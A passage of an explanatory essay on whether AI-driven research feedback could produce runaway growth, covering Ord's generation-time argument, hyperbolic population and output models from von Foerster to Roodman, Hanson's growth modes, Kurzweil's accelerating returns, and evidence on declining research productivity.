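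Feedback weakens the objection, because a higher A then raises E again. In the example, doubling E eventually raises A by a factor of 2^(λ/β), or 1.41. If E is proportional to A, effort then rises by another factor of 1.41, which raises A by a further factor of 1.19, and so on. The factors shrink towards 1, and effort ends up four times its original level, so the gain is larger but still one-off. With β = 0.5, the first doubling of effort would instead raise A fourfold, then by a further factor of 16, and so on without limit. So feedback overcomes both of Hanson's objections when λ exceeds β.

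Feedback raises the long-run growth rate even when it fails that test. If AI systems do the research and the hardware they run on grows at the rate n, growth settles at λn/(β − λ) instead of λn/β. In the example, it settles at 4 percent a year instead of 2.

### Why a quiet past settles little

On the mailing list that continued the debate, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about whether faster processors had ever sped up progress. Hanson pointed out that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that it had hardly changed pace in the twentieth century although computers became vastly faster. Finney replied that the world might still have too little computing power to contribute significantly. He expected computers to account for most of the combined human and machine thinking within a few decades. Hanson answered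 that even then, if computing power kept growing at its existing pace, the result might be a doubling every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

A few months later, Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) presented a model that helps to judge Finney's reply. In the model, people add to the world's knowledge at a constant rate, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. While computers contribute little, their speed grows almost exactly as it would under human research alone. When they do a tenth as much research as people, their speed grows only 10 percent faster. But if human research alone would double computer speed every two years, the singularity is then only about seven years away.

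In this model, decades of steady progress are almost no evidence about whether a runaway is coming. But λ = 1 and β = 0 are built into the model, so it cannot show that a runaway is likely. Moravec himself called its link between knowledge and computing power "surely too optimistic", because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. When he tried weaker links, the singularity still occurred if computing power grew as the square of knowledge, but growth was only exponential if computing power grew in proportion to knowledge.

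All these models also assume that research effort keeps pace with the technology. In a companion paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) gave reasons to doubt this for the economy as a whole. Production needs land, energy, trained people, specialised machines and much else, so a technology that greatly improves one of these usually adds little to final output. To cause explosive growth, a technology would have to improve almost every form of capital, enough to raise the return on even the worst investment anyone makes. He thought it hard to see how a single new technology could do that, though all new technologies together might in about a century and a half. The same doubt applies to research. If effort rises only with the square root of A, for example, a runaway requires λ to be more than twice β.

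### Feedback that takes time

Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Any positive s produces a singularity in the equation, but Ord shows that this is only because the equation uses powers of A. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead, it still increases without limit, but A remains finite at every date. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, which is called double exponential growth. Romer's model behaves the same way when the number of researchers grows exponentially.

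Ord's general test adds up the time that A needs for each small step on its way to infinity:

T = ∫ dA / f(A)

where f(A) is the yearly gain when the technology stands at level A. If the total is finite, there is a singularity at T, and otherwise there is none. Among continuous equations like this one, only a narrow range gives growth that is faster than exponential but free of a singularity. The range becomes far wider once the model allows for the time that feedback takes.

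When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder in steps, because each increase has to travel back to the microphone before it can cause the next. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. AI systems that build their successors also work in steps, which can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can occur before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite by then, however fast the gains grow.

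A singularity therefore requires steps that shrink towards zero. In a model published in 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined computers taking over the research that keeps Moore's law going. The first doubling of their speed takes two years. The computers then do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. At this rate, an infinite number of doublings fit into four years.

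The time each step takes also has to shrink fast enough. Suppose the nth step takes 1/n years. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if A grows by a larger factor at every step. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100 years, and a singularity occurs even if the nth step adds only 1/n to A.

The second process shows that a singularity need not look dramatic, since its A rises by only about 14 in the first million steps. The first process has no singularity, but its A could pass any level of practical interest within a few years. Whether a process has a singularity depends on what happens after infinitely many steps, and people would live through only the early ones.

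Ord concludes that this kind of feedback by default produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would never reach a singularity, though many readers of the economic models would expect one.

### Why a real process leaves the equation

Ord suggests reading the blow-up date as a deadline by which something missing from the equation must have taken over.

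A minimum generation time may well limit growth first. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better way of training the underlying model takes months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements if the slower parts stay the same. Once the steps stop getting shorter, growth becomes exponential if each step still brings the same percentage gain, though perhaps at a very fast rate.

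The technology may also approach a ceiling. Silicon chips and neural networks may both reach their limits far below what physics allows, and some skills may require training data that nobody has. Ord suggests an intelligence explosion could therefore pass through several phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as machines take over the research, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a levelling off. The hyperbolic equation would describe only the period of acceleration, but A might multiply many times over during it.

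The exponents can also change. The equation treats β as constant, but a field can run short of ideas suddenly or find a new source of them. Whether growth blows up depends on the whole path ahead, so measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the path. Ord accepts these measurements as evidence, but would also track how the returns to research are changing and how much further the generation time could fall.

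For some measures, reaching infinity would be unremarkable. A machine's average running time between failures becomes infinite if it stops failing, which only means its reliability has reached 100 percent. Ord thinks the time horizon is somewhat similar. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. A system with an infinite time horizon could complete tasks of the kind tested at any length, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

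Progress can be hard to manage even if it doesn't run away. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace.

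## Has change accelerated over human history?

Researchers applied the hyperbolic equation to human population decades before anyone applied it to AI software. If population and output have grown faster and faster for thousands of years, an explosion in this century would continue an old pattern. The evidence for this pattern depends on figures for periods when almost no one kept counts.

### Where the early figures come from

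For dates before modern censuses, historians estimate population from a few ancient counts and from estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reviewed the results for the research funder Open Philanthropy. Published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. One historical database lists its possible error as 1 percent for the year 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

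Population figures for the distant past are close to guesswork. Several series still use the ecologist Edward Deevey's 1960 estimate of 125,000 people a million years ago. Another estimate, half a million, came from multiplying an inhabited area by a population density, but Roodman found that the published area and density give 9.65 million.

World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, is even harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated average incomes for AD 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman assumes bare subsistence at $400 per person a year, and he fills the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. This rule makes average income drop slightly after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. Brad De Long, another economic historian, used a different rule and estimated that income rose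 by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison estimated that it fell by 3 percent. Output estimates for early dates are therefore based mostly on population estimates and add little independent evidence.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960, the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a forecast in *Science* from 24 estimates of world population over some 2,000 years. They reasoned that most animals compete for food and space, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive, and its growth rate might rise with its size. The curve that fitted best was

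N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The typical error was only 7 percent. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his day to predict its end date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The formula reaches infinity late in 2026. The exact date in the paper's title, Friday, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. That day has now passed, and population was far below the curve.

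| Middle of year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5 percent |
| 1993 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.0 percent |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8 percent |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0 percent |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion | 29 percent |

The last column shows why the fit had to fail. Population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), but the formula requires the growth rate to keep rising. Total population took longer to fall behind because it was ahead of the curve in 1960 and kept growing fast for years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and that population dropped below the curve only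 around 1993.

The reason was the demographic transition. As countries develop, death rates fall before birth rates do, so population grows quickly and then slows. The global fertility rate fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015 to 2020. One explanation that Roodman cites is that technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that a more capable population would also grow faster, but past a certain level of wealth the opposite happened. They had also urged governments to halve the birth rate, which is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The UN expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

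### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's curve did not explicitly include technology. The economist Michael Kremer added it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using a population series that starts in one million BC. In his model, better technology before industrialization let the population grow until income fell back to subsistence, so it fed more people without leaving them richer. A larger population also had more inventors, and because everyone could use their inventions, technology advanced faster.

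Together these produce a hyperbola. Let output be A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. If income per person always returns to the same level, P must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If technology's growth rate is c·P, then

growth rate of P = c·P / (1 − α)

and the growth rate is proportional to population, much as von Foerster had found. Kremer let the data choose the power of P. For the period up to 1960 he obtained 1.22, give or take about 0.11, where the model has 1.

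He also had a test that did not depend on the long series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans arrived. They did, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports the mechanism, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of population.

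The demographic transition broke the first half of Kremer's loop, since richer countries now turn better technology into higher incomes instead of more children. The research group AI Impacts points out in *Historical economic growth trends* that this limit is biological and might not hold where machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. A factory might double its output of computers every year, which is faster than a human population can grow.

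### Roodman's random histories

Roodman's own model uses output instead of population and allows for luck. In outline, it is

growth rate of Y = c·Y^B + d + random shocks

where Y is world output and d is a small negative constant that represents decay. The exponent B has the same role as s in Ord's model of AI research, so any value above zero leads to a singularity. Each shock also affects everything after it. An epidemic that delays the wheel by a thousand years delays all the inventions that depend on wheels.

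Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the economy reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations. Adding Deevey's prehistoric figures moved the median year to 2041, and also switching from ten-yearly to yearly data after 1950 moved it to 2060. With population alone, the median was 2175.

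However, the model that includes the prehistoric figures, when run from one million BC, gives only a 2 percent chance that human growth would ever take off. Either our ancestors were very lucky, or one set of constants cannot describe both the Stone Age and the present. The preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BC, does better, but it underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates it in every decade since 1960.

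The size of that recent error follows from the formula for the time left until the blow-up, T = 1/(s·g), where s is the exponent and g is the growth rate. In 2019, with 28 years to go and an exponent of 0.55, the economy should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year, ignoring the shocks. By Roodman's figures, it had taken 19 years to double, or about 3.7 percent growth a year.

The same formula explains why published dates for infinity tend to fall within a few decades of the last data point. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives 23 July 2005 for a curve fitted to world output from AD 1 to 1973, a period that ends with very rapid growth. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052, give or take ten years, from data that ran to about 2000. If growth stays at 3 percent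 and the exponent at 0.55, the projected date is always 61 years away. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047.

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could grow enormously or collapse. He does not expect output to become infinite. In one of his simulations, production depletes natural resources, and output begins to explode and then falls to zero.

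### A smooth curve or a series of jumps?

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history differently. In his account, output grows at a roughly constant percentage rate for a very long time, until a new way of making a living takes over and grows at a much higher constant rate. He fitted three such growth modes to the last two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Became dominant | Growth in output it brought |
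|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 590-fold so far |

A new mode of growth can start long before anyone could detect it in total growth. Suppose that 99 percent of an economy grows by 1 percent a year and the other 1 percent grows by 10 percent. Total growth accelerates from 1.1 percent a year at first to 4.8 percent after fifty years and 9.8 percent after a hundred, even though each part's growth rate stays constant.

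The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson found a similar ratio between hunting and the growth of animal brains before it. If the next jump is of similar size, output will double every one to three weeks. By his estimates, the jump would probably come within about a century. In one scenario, the new mode of growth first adds noticeably to the economy's growth in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before. Hanson thought the evidence was weak because it consists of three ratios. His later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, gives a looser estimate of a doubling every month or faster.

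In one impressive check, Hanson fitted a simpler version with four modes only to data up to 1900. It implied that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and output grew 37-fold. But he preferred the three-mode version, which implied only 22-fold growth. That version also gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 11 percent a year, while the economy of 2000 was doubling roughly every 15 years. Hanson explained the gap by saying that industry was still taking over and would outweigh the older economy only around 2020. If so, growth should have been climbing towards 11 percent since then, but it has slowed.

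If economic growth follows a smooth hyperbola, its rate rises whenever the economy gets bigger, so sixty years in which the economy expanded without growing faster are evidence against the curve. If growth instead comes in a series of jumps, a steady rate is normal between them and is little help in predicting the next one.

Historical data could distinguish them by showing whether the growth rate rose steadily or stayed flat during the farming era. Standard estimates put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after it, which looks like acceleration. But if the true figure for AD 1 were 50 percent higher, which is well within the stated error, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth would have slowed.

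Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined these data along with newer archaeological estimates and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before industrialization. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a single increase in the growth rate around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

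Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the post, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but he did not think this favoured jumps. Three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, so they ought to fit better even if the underlying process is smooth, and growth after 1500 rises more gradually than a simple jump would allow. The extra adjustable numbers also weaken Hanson's comparison, in which his curves missed the data by an average of less than 2 percent and a hyperbola by 10 percent.

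In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objected that the post mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (B equals 1), while a singularity requires only that B be above zero. He accepted that acceleration may have come in episodes, but a series of jumps can also produce a singularity. If each growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last and brings a similar amount of growth, infinitely many modes fit into a finite time, as the doublings do in Solomonoff's model.

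Physicists who fit curves to population have not settled the question either. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, divides those years into three hyperbolic episodes and finds no take-off from stagnation. Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth until 3000 BC, a slow acceleration until about 1700 and then an abrupt change to a much steeper hyperbola, which lasted until 2000. He links the change to fossil fuels.

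Even with these uncertainties, it is clear that population growth has accelerated. Population once took roughly a thousand years or more to double, and in the twentieth century it doubled in about forty. No plausible error in the early figures could explain a difference that large. However, how growth behaved between 10,000 BC and 1500 is unknown, and gradual acceleration would look most different from a sudden jump in that period.

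### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil makes a broader claim about technology and evolution as a whole. He argues that each stage of an evolutionary process provides the tools for the next, so the next arrives sooner. Cells took billions of years to appear and develop, tools and language took far less, and computers took only decades. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years and concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That total applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000 years.

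His best evidence is a record of calculating machines since about 1900. The amount of computing that a fixed sum could buy doubled about every three years early in the century, every two years around the middle and every year by the end. This is a measured quantity, and its growth rate did rise, but it covers only computing, the technology that improved fastest.

For technology in general, he relied on lists of milestones, from the origin of life through farming and printing to the personal computer. His chart plots each event by how long ago it happened and how long it was until the next one. When both axes are logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line that heads towards the present.

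The biologist P. Z. Myers, among others, objected that such a chart shows mainly how people choose milestones. If someone lists one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to the last decade, each gap is a tenth of the one before, and the line is straight whatever the events were. People choose milestones in roughly this way because they remember recent inventions in detail and compress the distant past. A scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar line that ended in 1500.

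In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil answered with fifteen lists by different compilers, which show much the same trend. Combining the lists averages out individual taste, but it cannot remove a bias the compilers share, and they all looked back from roughly the same moment. Population figures are poor, but they are better evidence of acceleration than the lists because nobody has to decide which people were important.

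Another common objection is that individual technologies follow S-curves, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as they approach a limit. Kurzweil agrees but argues that when one technology nears its limit, the pressure to improve produces another that takes over, so improvement continues from one technology to the next. Computing moved in this way from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller, and by then transistors were available.

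The reply works for computing so far, but it needs two further assumptions. The first is that each technology has a successor. Airliners reached roughly their present cruising speed with the jets of the late 1950s, and Concorde, which was twice as fast, stopped flying in 2003 without a replacement. The second is that successors arrive faster or bring larger gains than before. If each S-curve lasts twenty years and brings a thousandfold improvement, the sequence as a whole grows only exponentially.

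### A century and a half of steady growth

In *Singular Simplicity*, a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that technology changed everyday life more between the 1880s and the 1960s than in the decades since. Someone born in a rich country in 1880 grew up with oil lamps and horses, and lived to see electric light, cars, airliners, antibiotics and television. Someone born in 1960 has seen computers, the internet and mobile phones transform communication and office work, but kitchens, roads and houses have changed much less.

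The comparison has some of the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because the answer depends on which changes one counts. A person who spends most of the day at a screen may well disagree with Nordmann. But his example shows that faster computers need not change how people live by an equal amount, and national accounts also show no general acceleration. By Roodman's figures, output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, through the arrival of railways, electricity and computers. At that rate, it doubles about every 41 years.

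Productivity growth may even have slowed in percentage terms. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, studied the part of output that extra workers and machines do not explain, which economists treat as a measure of technology. He found that in many countries it rises by about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly falls. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this pattern against exponential growth and found strong evidence for fixed additions, even when they began by assuming that exponential growth was much more likely. In Philippon's model of the distant past, the yearly addition stays the same for long periods and occasionally changes size, which is closer to Hanson's jumps than to a hyperbola.

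Official output figures probably miss some gains, such as better medicines and free online services. De Long thought that counting such gains would multiply output growth between 1800 and 2000 by a further factor of four. Spread evenly over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which raises the growth rate but does not make it accelerate. Rich countries have employed more and more researchers to produce this steady growth.

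## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

American research effort grew about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the start. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) concludes from this comparison and several narrower ones that each researcher now contributes far less to growth than before. The paper is the main evidence against the view that human research speeds itself up.

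### Counting researchers by their pay

The economists define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. If a thousand people once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year, and it now takes two thousand people to do the same, research productivity has halved.

Companies rarely publish how many people work on a given product, but many report what they spend on research and development (R&D). Growth per dollar of R&D would be a misleading measure of research productivity, because wages rise as the economy grows. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each, or $100 million a year. If salaries double over forty years and the same number of researchers still produce the same growth, the laboratory costs $200 million a year and growth per dollar has halved.

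Bloom and colleagues therefore divide R&D spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuously compounded growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and found that research effort had grown 18-fold.

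| Year | Growth of transistor count | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Growth per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 35 percent | 1 | 35 |
| 2014 | 35 percent | 18 | 1.9 |

Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, so it halved about every ten years. If it had stayed constant, the researchers of 2014 would have doubled the transistor count every six weeks.

The same figures give β, the exponent for rising difficulty. Research productivity falls β times as fast as the technology grows, so β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count raised the effort needed for the next one by about 14.4 percent. Over the 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, these increases compounded to an 18-fold rise in the effort needed.

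The measured growth in research effort depends on which spending is counted. Counting only the share of each firm's research that its patents link to semiconductors gives 8-fold growth, and a broader count gives 26-fold. Intel's figures alone would give 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. Across the two industry-wide counts, β ranges only from about 0.14 to 0.22.

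### Crops, medicine and firms

Chips might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation elsewhere. The crop figures in this table count only research on better seeds.

| Case | Period | Growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9 percent | 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3 percent | 6.3 |
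| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | −3.4 percent | 2.5 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1 percent | 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5 percent | – |
| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | 4-fold | −11.1 percent | 1.1 |

Yields of the four crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year throughout. When the economists also counted research on pesticides and other crop protection, the declines in research productivity were smaller. Cotton was the one clear exception, with a rise of 1.3 percent a year.

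American life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so a percentage growth rate is a poor measure of medical progress. For drugs, the economists counted new approvals, which showed little trend while research effort grew. For cancer, they divided the years of life saved by the number of published clinical trials. Each trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and to just over one by 2006. But this ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. The result also depends heavily on how effort is measured. If every publication on cancer counts as effort, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

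The evidence from firms covers more of the economy but is less precise. A company's sales can grow because of advertising or a merger, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. The economists added a check on American manufacturers to their 2020 article. According to Bui's (2025) slides on the article, they counted scientists directly, without any wage adjustment, and still found that research productivity fell by 6 percent a year.

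### The whole economy

Falling returns within each field would matter little if people kept opening new fields where progress was easy at first, as steam power gave way to electricity and then to semiconductors. Figures for the whole economy test this, because they include the new fields. Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines do not explain. Its growth rate fell by a factor of about 1.8 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose by a factor of 23. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

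These figures gave β as 3.4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the published estimate as 3.1, or 2.4 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ = 3/4). If β is 3.1 and there is no duplication, each percentage point of growth requires more than eight times as much research once productivity has doubled.

Total research effort can be a misleading measure because a growing economy makes more kinds of product. If the number of researchers per product stayed the same, each product could improve at a steady rate even while total effort rose sharply. The case studies count against this explanation, because effort on corn alone, or on computer chips alone, grew many times over. It remains possible, though the economists thought it unlikely, that all the additional researchers worked on existing products while a constant number kept opening new fields as productively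 as ever.

A runaway requires β to be less than λ. Chips would meet that condition and the whole economy would be far from meeting it, but their values of β are not directly comparable because β depends on what A measures. If a chip's speed doubled only when its transistor count quadrupled, the same research history would give a β of about 0.4 for speed instead of 0.2 for transistors. Doubling the transistor count is also a far smaller step for the economy than doubling its overall productivity.

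### The burden of knowledge

In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study above) proposed a reason why research might get harder. Newcomers to a field have to learn what others already know before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing, so they have to study for longer or specialise in a narrower area. Specialists know less outside their own area, so they have to work in larger teams.

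Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing. Researchers studying science have also found that teams are growing. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, compared several long-run changes in research between 1945 and 2010 on a common scale and found that team size had increased most.

Longer training alone explains little of the decline. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career, while research productivity in the American economy fell 41-fold. Narrow expertise and the effort of coordinating teams could lower productivity more, but their effects are harder to measure. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that Jones used a model to connect his findings to economic growth and did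 not test the connection in data.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that new papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning that they were less likely to displace the work they built on. The study covered almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

The disruption index uses citations from the five years after a paper appears. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original but none of the works in the original's reference list, −1 if it cites the original and any of those works, and 0 if it cites only those works. The index is the average of these scores. If five later papers cite only the original, two cite both and three cite only its references, the index is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. An index near 1 suggests that the paper made its predecessors unnecessary.

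A paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1, the top score, as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found 972,161 such papers in the original data. A software bug had left them out of the charts of scores, but they were still in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed the top-scoring papers and patents, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents became much smaller. They then checked random samples of those with no recorded references and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did have references. Entries with missing references became rarer over time, so they argued that the falling average mostly reflected better record-keeping.

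In their 2025 reply, Park and colleagues removed papers without references from the critics' own database. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the 13.6-point rise in women's participation on the same scale. They also objected that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research, but millions of editorials, obituaries and similar items, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides. The database behind the original study included 48 of the papers the critics had looked up and had correct references for 45 of them.

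Both sides can be partly right, because most papers' scores lie close together. In Park and colleagues' figures, a median paper and one at the 93rd percentile differ by 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A change too small to stand out in a chart of averages can therefore move a typical paper far down the ranking. The decline is probably real, but missing references exaggerated it in the original averages. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of about a hundred studies, also lists declines in products, music and visual art, some of them found without citations.

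Even if the average has really declined, the number of breakthroughs may not have. Adding a thousand routine papers to a hundred disruptive ones lowers the average without changing the number of disruptive papers. The index is therefore weaker evidence about the pace of progress than the figures on research effort.

### Ideas or markets?

Bloom and colleagues inferred the output of new ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas in their figures. Fort and colleagues instead counted patents across all American private firms with employees, and treated the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth.

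They found that patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2016. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its R&D spending typically obtained about 20 percent more patents, and by the end of the period about 39 percent more. Their method tended to understate any increase, because they adjusted spending for consumer prices, which rise more slowly than researchers' wages. Patents per dollar fell among listed companies, but these companies' share of patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent, which makes the earlier study's sample of listed firms less representative.

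More patents could mean more trivial ones, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. These rose relative to R&D too. The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. The slowdown after the early 2000s was in the growth that firms' own patents did not account for.

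Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* concludes that markets are at fault. If farmers don't buy a better seed, yields stagnate even though plant breeders succeeded. The essay cites research finding that less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones, and that firms lagging behind their industry's leaders became less likely to catch up.

This explanation fits crops and company sales better than chips. The number of transistors on a chip does not depend on whether the best firms win customers, yet keeping its growth rate steady still required 18 times the effort. Counting patents also leaves part of the original problem in place. Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock, and increasing that stock by 10 percent takes ten new patents for a firm with 100 but a hundred for a firm with 1,000. They acknowledge that a larger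 yearly flow of patents does not guarantee a higher growth rate of ideas. But they also found that the country's total patent stock had grown faster over the period, with large swings, which one would not expect if ideas were steadily running out.

The two studies therefore disagree more about the cause than about the trend. In both, R&D has grown much faster than the economy's growth rate. If markets are the cause, better competition policy could restore some of the lost growth, but a shortage of ideas would be harder to fix.

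*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers one explanation for how growth can be slow even when research succeeds. In American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, an additional dollar of R&D became much more effective at raising a firm's productivity. But innovations also became obsolete faster, because rivals' innovations displaced them. Each firm gains from its research, but the industry as a whole gains less because some of the new work only replaces other recent work.

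### Steady growth as an achievement

Research productivity falls by definition whenever effort rises and percentage growth does not. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 paper, asks why a constant percentage should be the benchmark. The question is a good one for chips, because the last doubling before 2014 added about 1.5 million times as many transistors per chip as the first one after 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher achieved far more in absolute terms.

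Across the whole economy, the average researcher's contribution to productivity fell in absolute terms as well as in percentage terms. Total factor productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year and roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, but its growth rate fell by a factor of 1.8. The absolute gain per year was therefore less than twice as large at the end as at the start, while research effort had grown 23-fold.

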